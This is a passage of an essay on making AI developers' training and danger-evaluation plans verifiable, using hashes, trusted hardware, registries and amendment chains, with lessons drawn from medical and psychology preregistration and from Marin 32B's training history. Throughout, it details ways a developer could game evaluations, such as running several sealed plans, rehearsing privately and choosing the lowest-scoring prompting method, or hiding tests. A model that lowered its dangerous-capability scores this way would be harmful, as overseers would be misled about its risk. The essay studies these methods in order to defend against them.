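A locked plan and an honest-looking score still leave open whether the score came from the model in the checkpoint log. The protected area of the chip that Scher and Thiergart describe could supply that link. It is called a trusted execution environment, and even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter its memory. The procedure would go as follows:

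1. The developer loads the weights into the protected area, and the auditor loads the tasks and the test program. Neither can read what the other has loaded.
2. The hardware hashes everything inside.
3. It runs the test and signs a statement of the hashes and the score:

   Sign(H(weights) ‖ H(program) ‖ H(tasks) ‖ H(plan) ‖ score)

4. The auditor compares the first hash with the checkpoint log and the fourth with the committed plan.

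*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a system of this kind, which publishes the signed results in a public registry so that users can check that the model they are using went through the audit. The researchers built a prototype and ran typical benchmarks on Llama 3.1, an openly available model from Meta. The published outline does not include a hash of a committed plan, but adding one would be a small change.

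The hashes have to cover the same bytes. Developers often compress a model's weights before release, and the compressed file has a different hash from the checkpoint. The plan therefore has to specify the compression method, and the auditor has to be able to repeat it.

A signed statement proves that one test took place as described, but not that it was the only one. A developer could run the test ten times in the protected area and publish the statement with the lowest score. To prevent this, the hardware would have to number its tests, or the registry would have to record every test when it starts. The developer would then have to explain the other nine tests.

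The method also depends on how well the chips resist tampering by their owner. Scher and Thiergart noted in late 2024 that Nvidia's AI chips already supported confidential computing, and they expected minimal versions of such testing soon. They doubted that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced government. They added that even a perfectly authenticated test may reveal little, because the science of testing models for many important properties is still young.

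Zero-knowledge proofs could verify a reported score without special hardware. The developer would prove that weights matching the logged hash give that score on the committed tasks with the committed settings. Answering test questions does not involve backpropagation, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list among their open problems for training. But the proof would have to cover every token the model generates. In a hacking test, much of the model's input comes from the computers it is attacking, and the proof would not cover what those computers did. No developer of a large model appears to have published a danger-test result with such a proof, and protected hardware looks much closer to practical use.

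### Room for exploration

Fixed plans are a poor fit for red-teaming, which provides some of the most useful safety testing. Red-teamers attack a model and follow up whatever seems to work, so they can't list their best attacks in advance. Economists have had a similar argument about registering their analysis plans. Kasy and Spiess (2022), in *Rationalizing Pre-Analysis Plans*, report that critics fault such plans for their costs and for preventing valid discoveries.

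Carro and colleagues give the usual reply, that a plan restricts only what a developer can present as planned. Testers can try anything they like, as long as they label the results as exploratory in the report. PREP-Eval is also meant to run in cycles, so an attack that a red team discovers in one round can go into the plan for the next. The worked examples in *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a summary of the protocol by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, include a red-teaming search for prompts that make GPT-3 give false answers.

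This reply seems right, but labeling a result exploratory doesn't settle what the developer should do with it. For danger tests, that should depend on whether the result makes the model look more or less dangerous. Suppose the planned test gives 40%, and the day before release a red-teamer finds a prompt that raises the score to 55%. The developer should act on that result even though the prompt wasn't in the plan, because an attacker could find it too. If someone instead finds a prompt that lowers the score from a planned 50% to 40%, the developer shouldn't be reassured, because an attacker would use the original prompt.

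Alarming exploratory results can also be flukes. A team that tries a thousand prompts will find some that score high by luck, and repeating the test on reserved tasks would identify most of these. The developer can keep the safeguards on in the meantime. A plan can make this a rule by stating that exploratory results can trigger safeguards but that the developer can lift them only based on the planned test's results.

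## Ways around a commitment that is formally kept

A developer can publish a hash, get a genuine timestamp, later reveal a matching file, and still mislead the people who rely on the commitment. None of the methods below requires forgery. Psychologists and medical researchers have dealt with most of them for years and have measured how much registering a plan helps.

### Sealing several plans

A developer could seal eight evaluation plans for one model, each naming a different danger test, then run all eight tests and reveal only the plan with the most reassuring result. Yamada (2018), in *How to Crack Pre-registration*, calls this "overissuing" when researchers do it with nearly identical experiments. Reviewers seldom notice, because they don't know what else the researcher has registered.

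If each plan has a one-in-five chance of a favourable result, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one looks good is

1 − 0.8⁸ = 83%.

With a single plan, it would be 20%. Plans that share most of their tasks tend to give similar results, so they help the developer less.

A registry can remove the gain with four rules:

1. The registry checks who is registering and numbers each organisation's plans in order.
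2. Each entry states publicly which model it covers and when the developer must open it.
3. Nobody can withdraw an entry.
4. The developer must open every entry and report the result, even for a test it abandoned.

Readers then see all eight results. If each plan has a one in five chance of looking good, an average of 1.6 out of eight will, so one or two good results mean little. If any alarming result triggers safeguards, the extra plans hurt the developer, because the chance that all eight look good is 0.2⁸, or about one in 390,000.

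Without the identity check, a developer could register its spare plans through a subsidiary. The developer gives up some secrecy, since competitors can count its entries and guess how many models it is working on. Somebody also has to pay for the registry and follow up on late entries.

For training runs, the late random value V described earlier gives extra protection. If the seed is H(c ‖ V), and the commitment c covers both the run configuration and the evaluation plan, a model trained under one plan has the wrong starting weights for any other. A developer who committed to eight plans would then need eight training runs to have a valid model for each. Tests are much less expensive to repeat, so the registry still has to count them.

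*Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026) describes a registry that works roughly like this. The University of Edinburgh has run it since 2012 for parapsychology (research on alleged psychic abilities). Its administrators post each accepted plan publicly, and researchers can't change or withdraw it once testing has begun. By November 2025 the registry held 53 plans for confirmatory studies, which test a stated hypothesis. Researchers had posted results for 38, eight were outstanding and five had been discontinued, which leaves two unaccounted for. Because the plans are public, readers can see that more than a quarter have no posted results.

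### Rehearsing in private, then registering

A developer can also run the test first and register afterwards. Yamada calls this PARKing, short for "pre-registering after the results are known". It takes so little work that it tempts people who would never invent data. A researcher with a finished manuscript can submit its introduction and methods section as the plan. Yamada saw no way for a journal to detect this, since the dates on data files are easy to forge.

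If the test questions depend on a random value issued after registration, the developer has to repeat the test on questions it could not have known. This removes results that came from luck, but the developer can still use what it learned in private trials. Suppose it privately tries five ways of prompting a model on hacking tasks. Four score near 50%, and the fifth confuses the model and scores 35%. The developer registers the fifth, waits for the random value, runs the new tasks and gets about 35% again. The timestamp, random value and score are all genuine, even though the developer picked the prompting method with the lowest score.

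Yamada's remedy is to have an independent laboratory do the experiment. The journal would choose the laboratory, because researchers who picked their own would have a conflict of interest, and would send it the registered plan without the researchers' names. Universities or funding agencies would pay. For an AI developer, the equivalent is an outside tester who can add their own prompts and tools to the registered ones. That takes money and time, and the developer has to give outsiders access to an unreleased model, probably with its safeguards off.

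A cheaper measure is to require the developer to list in its plan every related test it has already run. Some forms on OSF, the registry that Xu and Chen used, ask researchers whether they have already collected or looked at their data. A developer can still lie, but there will be a record of the false statement.

### Plans that fit any result

A plan to "assess hacking ability with suitable tests and respond appropriately" rules out nothing. According to Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, a plan has to describe every phase of the work, allow only one reading of each point, and explicitly exclude doing anything else.

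One study scored 105 psychology plans on how well they restricted 29 choices that researchers could exploit, such as which participants to exclude. A choice scored 0 if the plan left it open and 3 if the plan fixed it and ruled out alternatives. Plans written on a free-form template had a median score of 0.57. The median was 0.81 for plans that were written on a form with 26 detailed questions and that staff had checked for completeness. The highest-scoring plan received 1.47.

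The scoring was strict. For instance, no plan got credit for ruling out a switch to another main outcome, because none said explicitly that it would report no other, though many researchers probably thought this was implied. The comparison between forms is also imperfect, since researchers chose their own form and those who used the detailed one could win $1,000. But neither problem easily explains why two people who counted the hypotheses in each plan agreed only 14% of the time. If an auditor can't tell how many predictions a plan contains, they can't check whether the final report leaves one out.

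Vague plans can look better than precise ones in an audit. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) checked whether psychologists had followed their registered plans, and counted a plan as followed wherever the article was compatible with it. One plan listed possible variables for a statistical model without fixing the model, so the article counted as following the plan when it reported a specific one. The researchers couldn't check 11 of the 38 plans, seven because they lacked basic details and four because it was unclear which document was the final plan.

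AI testing has the same problem. Singapore's government-backed testing programme asks participants to publish their pass thresholds. The developer of PRML reports on Manifund that three of the programme's 29 published case studies let a reader work out the decision rule, and only one gives a numerical threshold. This developer sells a tool for fixing thresholds, and some participants may have set theirs in unpublished documents.

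Judging by the scores above, detailed forms help. A developer could also give its plan to two people who have not seen any results and ask them what it requires for each of several invented scores. If they disagree, the wording should be revised. This check takes hours for each plan, and a tightly worded plan will need more amendments later.

### Tests too weak to find anything

A precise plan can still be a bad one. In the earlier example, the model truly solves 50% of hacking tasks, and a score of 45% or more requires stricter safeguards. The model scores below that line 7% of the time on a test of 200 tasks, but 38% of the time if the plan specifies only ten. A developer could also commit to a multiple-choice quiz about hacking, which may be a poor measure of whether the model can break into a real network.

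Cryptography can't show whether a plan is good, because a hash function accepts any string of bytes and protects a worthless plan just as well as a good one. Judging whether a test would detect a dangerous ability takes someone who understands the ability and how to measure it.

The plan can make that judgement easier by stating how likely the test is to flag a model that is really over the threshold. Scientists call this calculation a power analysis, and preregistration seems to encourage it. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies without preregistration. The preregistered studies based their sample size on a power analysis in 55% of cases, against 23% for the others, and their median sample was 216, against 116. Preregistration may not explain the difference, since psychologists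 who preregister may simply be more careful. Making a test more likely to flag a model over the threshold also requires more tasks.

### Leaving a plan sealed

If a plan turns out badly, the developer can decline to open it and call it confidential. This has happened in medicine with an ordinary document. *COMPare*, a project that checked clinical trials against their plans (Goldacre, Drysdale et al., 2019), asked for a trial plan that the published report described as available on request. The drug company Gilead Sciences replied that the plan was confidential, and the journal then corrected its statement about availability.

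A registry can set a deadline for opening plans and tell readers how to treat any that are still closed after it. Suppose half of all plans turn out badly, developers never open those, and they open all the good ones except the 5% they have genuinely lost. Of every 1,000 plans, 525 stay closed, and 500 of these (95%) turned out badly. Readers would be right to treat a closed plan as an unfavourable result. They can do this only if they know the plan exists, so the registry must not allow withdrawals. OSF allows them, and one plan in Bakker and colleagues' sample had been withdrawn by its authors.

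The developer can also give a copy of the plan and its salt to an escrow holder, an independent party that will open them at the deadline. The holder has to recompute the hash when it receives the copy, because otherwise the developer could deposit a different file. Escrow also prevents the developer from using a lost salt as an excuse. But the developer has to trust the holder with its secrets, and the holder becomes a target for thieves. Splitting the file so that two holders must cooperate to read it would reduce the risk, though either holder could then block the opening.

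### Reviewing the plan before the run

Vague wording and weak tests are both reasons to have someone review the plan while the developer can still change it. In Registered Reports, a format used by scientific journals, reviewers judge the question and the methods before the researchers collect data. If the reviewers approve, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results, so the researchers have much less reason to want a particular one. Review also makes secret rehearsal riskier, as do the comments that PREP-Eval invites.

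An AI developer could show its plan to a reviewer under a confidentiality agreement, revise it and then seal it. The reviewer would sign the final hash, so the developer couldn't seal a different version. This would add delay, reveal the plan to more people, and require reviewers who are both expert and independent.

The best evidence that review matters comes from comparing how often registered and unregistered studies report positive results. Unregistered studies should report more positive results if researchers pick outcomes after seeing the data. The last row of the table comes from van den Akker and colleagues. The other rows come from Wiseman and Watt, who collected earlier figures and added their own for the Edinburgh registry.

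| Studies compared | Did anyone review the plan's quality first? | Positive, registered | Positive, unregistered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered Reports in psychology | Yes | 44% | 96% |
| A forerunner of Registered Reports at a parapsychology journal, 1976–1992 | Yes | 8.4% | 28.4% |
| Edinburgh parapsychology registry | Yes | 16% | 46.6% |
| Psychology studies with a registration prize or badge | No | 69% | 68% |

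Two further comparisons mixed Registered Reports with ordinary registrations and found gaps of 15 and 18 percentage points. Wiseman and Watt conclude that registries reduce bad practice only when they involve substantial scrutiny and transparency. The pattern fits that view but doesn't prove it. Only the last row is limited to plans without such a review. Nobody assigned studies to the groups at random, and Watt co-founded the Edinburgh registry. Registered Reports also guarantee publication, so more negative results get into print. Van den Akker and colleagues point out that the 96% figure covers only the first hypothesis in each paper and counts partly supported hypotheses as positive, so it is probably inflated. Their own comparison has a weakness in the other direction, because they counted nearly every statistical result in unregistered studies, which may have included some that the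 researchers never meant as tests of a hypothesis.

The parapsychology figures also give a rough idea of what review can't fix. If psychic abilities don't exist, about 5% of hypotheses should pass the usual statistical threshold by chance. In the Edinburgh registry 16% did, even though reviewers had asked for revisions to almost every plan. Wiseman and Watt's possible explanations include poor randomisation and participants picking up information through their ordinary senses. Researchers can follow a plan perfectly even if it contains flaws like these.

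### Heart trials before and after registration

Medicine has the longest experience with compulsory registration. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards.

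All of the later trials, and none of the earlier ones, had been registered before publication. Registration required researchers to name their main outcome, so they could no longer measure many outcomes and present the best one as the aim of the trial. In 12 of the 25 later trials, some other heart-related outcome showed a significant benefit. If the researchers had been free to choose which outcome to present as the main one, 12 to 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%) could have reported a success, which is close to the earlier rate.

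Kaplan and Irvin tested some other explanations. Comparing a drug with an existing treatment makes a benefit harder to show, but later trials were no more likely to do this, and about 60% used a placebo in both periods. Publication bias is an unlikely cause, since nearly all trials of this size get published. They couldn't rule out that ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less for a new drug to add, or that the institute had become more involved in designing trials. They say their study can't show cause and effect.

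Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if its entry came before publication, which could be years after the trial began. Their table shows that 12 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 1997, when Congress passed the law that created the registry. The entries for those 12 can't show that the researchers chose the outcome before the trial started. Some researchers may have registered late but before seeing any results, which would still have prevented them from switching outcomes in response to the results.

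Other medical comparisons are less dramatic. Wiseman and Watt cite one that found no difference between registered and unregistered trials, and two in which unregistered trials reported larger effects. In an editorial on registration templates, Mellor et al. write that preregistration "seems to work" and link it to more null results and better studies. Carro and colleagues likewise write that it tends to reduce false positives. This favourable view seems fair for plans that somebody reviews, but doubtful for plans that nobody does.

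### Who compares the plan with the report

Registration lets readers discover that researchers switched outcomes, but only if someone compares the article with the registered plan. Over six weeks in late 2015, Goldacre's team checked all 67 trials published in five leading medical journals against their plans or registry entries, allowing any change that the article declared. They found undeclared discrepancies in 58 trials (87%) and sent the journal a correction letter for each.

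Many of these discrepancies were small. The team counted every missing secondary outcome and every measurement at the wrong time, and didn't judge whether a discrepancy changed a trial's conclusion. But 13 trials (19%) left out at least one main outcome altogether, and the average trial added 5.4 outcomes without saying they were new. For one trial, the team found three different lists of planned outcomes from the same period, in two registries and one protocol. This is similar to sealing several plans, though it may have been carelessness.

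The journals published 23 of the 58 letters, after a median delay of 99 days. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. The editors' objections, and the replies of Goldacre and colleagues, included these:

- **There is no space to report every planned outcome.** The articles had found space for hundreds of unplanned ones.
- **Planning in advance is "not an altar at which to worship".** The reporting rules that the journals were listed as endorsing allow changes, as long as the article declares them.
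- **Readers can compare the documents themselves.** Each comparison had taken the team between one and seven hours, and only 29 of the 67 trials had a pre-trial protocol that the public could read.
- **The team had made mistakes.** It had published its working for every trial, and knew of two errors among 756 discrepancies.

Goldacre and colleagues were a party to the dispute they were judging, but anyone can check their data sheets. Only one journal issued a formal correction about a trial's outcomes. The team had hoped to keep checking new trials but gave up because of the workload and because the journals rejected most of the letters.

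Undisclosed departures from plans are also common in psychology. Claesen and colleagues examined 27 studies that had earned a "Preregistered" badge from the journal *Psychological Science* between 2015 and 2017. Two followed their plans in full, one disclosed all its departures, and 24 had at least one departure that they did not fully disclose. Most often the researchers had changed the statistical analysis or the rules for excluding participants. Claesen and colleagues note that departures can be sensible or accidental. Disclosing them can be easy, as when one team reported that it had planned to test 80 children but tested 81 by mistake.

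Larger and later samples show similar results. *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology* compared 459 registered plans with the published articles and found that over half of the studies had dropped a hypothesis and over half had added one. *The Uptake of Preregistration* examined 134 preregistered sports science articles that stated a hypothesis. The registered plan contained no hypothesis for 80 of them and a different one for 13.

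Reviewers rarely look at the plan. *Some Data Indicating that Editors and Reviewers Do Not Check Preregistrations* examined the published reviews of 201 preregistered articles. An editor or reviewer reported opening the plan for 14% of them, and commented on how it related to the article for 10%. Others may have checked without mentioning it.

Putting the plan in front of reviewers doesn't seem to be enough either. Jones, Adams and colleagues, in *Peer Reviewed Evaluation of Registered End Points of Randomized Trials*, ran an experiment at 13 medical journals. At a randomly chosen point, each journal started giving reviewers a sheet with the trial's registered main outcome. Among the 173 accepted articles, the published outcome matched a clearly registered one in 38% of those reviewed without the sheet and 40% of those reviewed with it. The sample was too small to rule out a moderate improvement.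 Also, nobody had told the reviewers to reject articles that didn't match, and a mismatch had no automatic consequence.

An AI developer's plan needs a named person to compare it with the report, and a rule for what happens if the two differ. For example, a regulator could refuse to accept the test result or require a new test by outsiders.

### Where AI developers differ

Scientists usually want to find an effect, but a developer running a danger test usually hopes to find nothing, so some of the lessons from science are reversed. A drug company has a reason to run a strong trial, because a weak one will probably miss a real benefit and lose the company money. A weak danger test, however, gives the developer the answer it wants. If registration works for danger tests, they should produce more alarming results, whereas in medicine the sign that it worked was fewer successful trials. Tests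 for a drug's side effects are a closer comparison.

A developer also has no equivalent of a journal's promise to publish. A scientist with an approved Registered Report gets the same reward whatever the result. A developer that finds a dangerous ability may have to delay its product even if reviewers thought its plan was good, so it has a motive to evade the plan until the end.

Studies are much easier to repeat in AI than in medicine. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams point out that most AI research doesn't depend on recruiting volunteers, which they see as a chance to use larger samples. It equally gives developers a chance to rehearse. A developer can repeat a test of 200 tasks without anyone outside the company finding out, whereas nobody could secretly run a trial with thousands of heart patients eight times, because the hospitals, funders and patients would know. A developer can also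 hide whole training runs, and a registry of plans can't reveal them.

Trial registries are public, so a small team of volunteers was able to check 67 trials without anyone's permission. With sealed plans, only the auditor can do this check until the developer opens them.

In other ways, a developer's commitments are easier to check. A hash with an independent timestamp fixes a file more firmly than some registries fix an entry. Software can compare many of a plan's settings with those in a test log within seconds. Few developers build the largest models. At seven hours per test, the slowest pace in Goldacre's project, one person could check 50 tests of a new model by hand in about nine working weeks, and a team of five could do it in less than two.

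## Changes made during a run

Software can quickly find the differences between a plan and a run. There will usually be some, because even honest developers change their plans during a run. A large run lasts weeks or months, during which hardware fails and faults appear that smaller trials did not reveal. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes manual restarts for code changes as the norm. Hardly any developer could keep a commitment that treated every change as a breach, but a commitment must rule out some changes to be binding.

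### Marin 32B

Marin, a project that began at Stanford University, trains language models in the open and publishes its data, code and failures. In the summer of 2025 it trained a model with 32 billion parameters. Marin starts with a reasonable recipe and changes it as evidence comes in, so this run probably had more changes than most. Marin's retrospective describes the run in enough detail to reconstruct nearly all of the changes.

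Hardware availability led to the first changes. The run started on four groups of Google's TPU chips and used a batch of 8,192 texts per training step. By step 18,500, spare capacity was running low and the team was down to three groups. Since 8,192 isn't divisible by three, the team cut the batch to 7,680. At step 21,010, it moved to a reserved cluster and went back to 8,192.

The training loss also kept spiking and recovering. Some outsiders told the team the run was doomed, while others thought the spikes looked acceptable. Training programs usually cap the size of the gradients. Marin's cap was 1.0, but normal gradients measured about 0.2, and much larger ones often came just before a spike. At about step 56,400, the team lowered the cap to 0.2. The spikes continued, so at about step 72,200 the team added a filter that shrank any weight update more than two standard deviations above the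 recent average. It then accidentally disabled this filter from about step 74,000 to step 80,000.

At step 80,000 the spikes got out of control. The team first rebuilt the optimiser's stored values from the last good checkpoint, which steadied the run for a few thousand steps. It then tried a different optimiser, Muon, but that run also went wrong. Finally it added QK-Norm to the model's design, which keeps certain numbers inside the attention layers (the parts that relate each word to the others) from growing too large. According to its log of the repair, Marin kept the weights and the optimiser's stored values and warmed the learning rate up again rather than start again from scratch. The loss recovered after about 10 billion tokens, and the spikes disappeared.

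At step 160,000 the team began the final phase, in which it lowered the learning rate and added better data to the mix. The training loss shifted near step 190,000, which the team traced to poor shuffling. The finished model did well on most tests, but on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, it scored about 22 points below the weakest model in the comparison because GSM8K's test questions had got into the training data. The team had already changed its software to remove them, but the cluster still held an older copy of the data. Leaked questions normally raise a score, but these were in a different format from the test and seem to have made the model worse at the original format.

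It discarded the whole phase and restarted from step 160,000 with a better shuffle and different mathematics data. At about step 174,000 it added some Python code to the mix. The average score over 19 tests rose from 63.0 to 65.2, and the GSM8K score from 54.7 to 69.1. The discarded phase had used 1.07 trillion tokens, a sixth as many as the final model's 6.44 trillion.

### Trinity Large and SmolLM3

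Marin changes its runs on purpose, but developers with firmer plans also end up changing theirs. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters that finished training on 17 trillion tokens without any loss spikes. The first few runs had failed, though, because the sharing of work among the model's 256 experts collapsed. Single fixes helped only for a while. Short of time, the team made six changes at once, so it couldn't tell which of them had worked.

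The successful run changed along the way too:

- The team raised the batch from 12,288 to 16,384 texts after 4.9 trillion tokens.
- It upgraded the training software, which made training about 5% faster.
- It had developed a new way of mixing documents during the run, and the results were good enough that it used the method for the last phase instead of saving it for the next model.
- It had planned a small penalty, with a weight of 10⁻⁴, to keep certain values in the model from growing. Because of a bug, the actual weight was zero. It added the penalty partway through at 10⁻⁶, since larger values destabilised the model.

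The abstract of *Trinity*, an AI Council conference talk, describes the six changes as "mid-run". Sirovatka and colleagues write that the trouble occurred in the first few runs, and one of the six changes doubled the number of dense layers from three to six, which would normally mean starting a new run. Both descriptions can be true if the collapse came partway through an early run that the team then abandoned, and a dated record would show whether it did.

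Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes restarting the training of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, from the beginning. The model was due to train on 11 trillion tokens. Soon after launch, the team had to replace the program that feeds data to the model, and then reshuffle the data. Two days and about 1 trillion tokens after the relaunch, tests of the checkpoints showed the model doing worse than its smaller predecessor had at the same stage, although the loss curve looked fine. The new model was split across pairs of GPUs, and a bug gave both halves the same random seed, which made their starting weights too similar. The team fixed the bug and started over.

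With either of these two bugs, the settings, and so their hash, could have matched the plan while the code did something else with them. An auditor who repeated the training with the developer's committed code would have reproduced the bug and found nothing wrong. The developer would have kept its commitment without training the model it meant to train, and would have had to amend the commitment to fix the bug.

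### Marin's history as a chain of amendments

An amendment record can use the same kind of chain as the checkpoint log:

aᵢ = H(i ‖ aᵢ₋₁ ‖ changeᵢ ‖ reasonᵢ ‖ stepᵢ ‖ wᵢ ‖ approverᵢ ‖ saltᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the hash of the checkpoint from which training continues under the new plan, and a₀ is the timestamped hash of the original plan. The developer timestamps each aᵢ when filing it.

Marin kept no such chain. If it had, the entries would have looked roughly like this:

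| Entry | Step | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18,500 | Batch cut from 8,192 to 7,680 | Three groups of chips instead of four |
| 2 | 21,010 | Batch back to 8,192 | Move to a reserved cluster |
| 3 | about 56,400 | Gradient cap cut from 1.0 to 0.2 | Loss spikes |
| 4 | about 72,200 | Filter for unusually large updates | Spikes continued |
| 5 | about 74,000 to 80,000 | Filter off; filed late, as a deviation | Mistake |
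| 6 | 80,000 | Branch with rebuilt optimiser values, later abandoned | Spikes out of control |
| 7 | 80,000 | Branch with the Muon optimiser, later abandoned | Entry 6 failed |
| 8 | 80,000 | Branch with QK-Norm, which became the main run | Entries 6 and 7 failed |
| 9 | 160,000 | First final phase, later discarded | Recipe from an earlier model |
| 10 | 160,000 | Second final phase, with new shuffle and mathematics data | Test questions in the data; poor shuffling |
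| 11 | about 174,000 | Python code added | None given |

The entries appear in the order they were filed, which isn't always the order of training. Entry 10 goes back to step 160,000, although the phase in entry 9 had already run to step 192,000. The checkpoint hash shows where each branch starts, so an auditor can trace the final model back through entries 10 and 8 to the original run.

With timestamps and deposited checkpoints, the auditor could also repeat a short stretch of training after step 56,400 to check that the lower cap was in force. The date of entry 10, which describes the leaked questions, would be the most useful thing to establish, because from outside, Marin's last two phases look the same as training two endings and keeping the one with the better scores. If the entry was on file before the second ending had any scores, the auditor would know that Marin had a reason to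 reject the first ending that didn't depend on how the second turned out. Marin's publication of both endings' scores also counts in its favour.

The chain wouldn't show whether a stated reason was the real one, or whether Marin had tried other branches without filing anything about them. It also wouldn't have recorded the accidental switch-off until somebody noticed it. An auditor who happened to repeat a stretch between steps 74,000 and 80,000 with the filter on would probably have got different weights, but the mismatch wouldn't show whether somebody had switched the filter off by mistake or on purpose.

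The approver field would also be a weak check in this case. According to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), one researcher kept the run going on most days, so the same person would often have proposed and approved a change. A signature would still be useful as a record of who was responsible.

Comparing the final settings with the original ones would also reveal unexplained changes. Marin's baseline had the learning rate falling over the last 40% of the steps. In the actual run, it fell over the last 32,000 of 192,000 steps, or about 17%, and the retrospective lists both figures without comment.

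Marin's retrospective on an earlier model, with about 8 billion parameters, suggests that dated entries are safer than a history written afterwards. Its overview of the phases puts one increase in the batch size at 50%, but its detailed account has the batch tripling, from about 4 million tokens to 12 million, and the accompanying rise in the learning rate fits a tripling. Marin warns that the document was written after the run and may contain minor inaccuracies. This one is harmless, but an auditor trying to repeat the run would need to know which figure is right.

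The developer should save a permanent checkpoint at every amendment. The 8-billion-parameter run kept permanent checkpoints only every 20,000 steps. Under that policy, an auditor checking the change at step 56,400 would have to train from step 40,000 to step 60,000 to compare a single result.

### Rules and ranges fixed in advance

Many changes need no amendment if the plan already provides for them. The plan can include a rule such as "If the average loss over 100 steps is more than 0.3 above the average of the previous 1,000, go back to the last checkpoint, skip the data used since then, and continue." Nobody has to decide anything during the run, and an auditor can check from the log that the developer followed the rule. Partway through its run, Marin adopted a rule of this kind, under which its software skipped any update more than two standard deviations above the recent average. The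 zero-knowledge design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accepts only changes that follow from a rule in the committed specification.

The trigger for a rule that changes the run should be something like the loss or a hardware fault, never the score on a danger test. Otherwise the developer could write a rule that sends the run back to an earlier checkpoint whenever the model looks dangerous, and repeat this until the model happens to score low. The plan should also limit how often a rule may fire. A run that has gone back thirty times has a problem that its planners didn't foresee, and somebody should look at it.

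Other changes fit within an allowed range. A plan could permit batch sizes from 7,000 to 9,000 texts and gradient caps from 0.1 to 1.0, which would have covered the first three of Marin's changes. The developer would still log the values in use at each step, because an auditor can't repeat the training without these values.

Wide ranges have the same weakness as vague plans. A plan that allows any learning rate from zero to ten times the usual value sets almost no limit. Planners are also unlikely to write a rule for something they are sure they won't need, so even the best rules would not have covered Marin's biggest change, which was adding QK-Norm. The team had considered QK-Norm before the run and decided against it because an earlier model and a trial with 70 billion parameters had both been stable without it.

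Some changes can't be in the original plan because they depend on data that doesn't exist yet. While training SmolLM2, the predecessor of SmolLM3, Hugging Face saw that the model was behind on mathematics and code, so it built two new datasets and added them mid-run. A commitment to the training data, such as a Merkle root, can't include documents that nobody has collected, so the developer would have to file a new root with an amendment.

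### Amendments, emergencies and stopping

By default, an amendment should take effect only after the developer has timestamped it. This needn't slow the run. At ByteDance, a non-urgent code change waits until a hardware failure stops the run, or until a set time, such as 24 hours, has passed. The wait is usually short on very large clusters. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* cites an average of one interruption every 2.78 hours during the training of Meta's Llama 3.1. A developer could write, approve and timestamp an amendment in that time. ByteDance already stores every change in a database to make it traceable and reproducible, so adding a hash and an outside timestamp would take little extra work.

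For urgent bugs, ByteDance halts the run immediately and applies the fix. A commitment should allow this if the developer keeps the last checkpoint from before the fix and completes the paperwork by a short deadline, say 24 hours. If the developer misses the deadline, the change counts as a deviation. The deadline must fall before the next scheduled danger test, because otherwise the developer could see the score first and write its reason for the change to fit.

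Real emergencies should be rare, since a developer can usually pause a run while somebody fills in a form. Trinity Large's cluster had 2,048 GPUs. At $2 per GPU-hour, leaving a cluster that size idle for an hour costs about $4,000, which is annoying but small compared with the cost of the whole run.

The plan should state that the developer may stop the run for safety at any moment, without permission, and explain later, so that nobody continues a worrying run for fear of breaching a commitment. But a developer that expects a bad result could hide it by ending the run the day before a danger test and claiming it stopped for safety. The plan can address this by requiring the usual closing entry and a test of the last checkpoint. Resuming the run, or starting a branch from one of its checkpoints, should require an ordinary amendment.

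### What clinical trials do

Clinical trials have a long-established procedure for changing a plan. The protocol carries a version number and a date, and each amendment creates a new version while the old ones stay on file. An ethics committee must approve an amendment before it takes effect, and a regulator must also approve important changes. A change that removes an immediate danger to participants does not need prior approval. Under EU rules, the organisation running the trial can make such a change at once but must notify the authorities within seven days.

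Researchers can record the date of a change and get it approved even if they made it to suit the results. Many drug trials therefore keep the results from the people who could change the plan. Patients and doctors don't know who is getting the drug, and the organisers don't see the outcomes for each group while the trial is running, so if they replace the main outcome, they can't pick the one that looks best. A separate monitoring committee does see the outcomes for each group, and can recommend stopping the trial if the drug is doing harm or has clearly worked. Statisticians are also supposed to settle the details of their analysis before they learn which group got the drug.

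An AI developer could copy this by having one group train the model and another test it for dangerous capabilities. The training staff would see the loss, the hardware data and ordinary benchmark scores, and would propose changes based on those. During the run, the testers would not share their results with the training staff, though they could tell them to stop if necessary. If the training staff changed the data mix a week before a test, outsiders would have less reason to suspect them of trying to keep a score under a threshold.

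The separation can't be complete. Hugging Face found the seed bug only because it was testing checkpoints, so hiding every score from the training staff would make runs worse. Ordinary scores also reveal a lot about dangerous abilities, since a model that suddenly gets much better at programming has probably gotten better at hacking too. The training staff may also need the danger scores to make the model safer, for instance by removing data about pathogens. Once the staff have seen those scores, the developer should judge the result on reserved tasks the staff have not seen. A team as small as Marin's would need outsiders to do the testing.

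Each amendment should therefore state which results from danger evaluations its author and approver had seen. Most of the benefit comes from this statement. An auditor can check it against the access records of the system that holds the scores, although the company keeps those records too. If an approver claims to have seen no results and the records show otherwise, the auditor can prove that the approver lied.

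Some machine-learning researchers already do something similar on a small scale. In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) studied how small language models lose grammatical rules learned earlier in training. They froze their plan and recorded every later change as a dated amendment. Under their rules, they may not add random seeds to an experiment after reading its result. They may add seeds only through an amendment filed before they read the results from those seeds, which prevents them from training more models until one gives the result they want.

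They also trained 18 models that they promised not to look at until a final replication, when the frozen software will score each one once. Readers have to trust them to keep that promise. But they report that 22 of their 42 registered predictions were correct, 12 were wrong and 8 were impossible to score under their own rules. They would probably have done better if they had been peeking.

### Changing the evaluation plan

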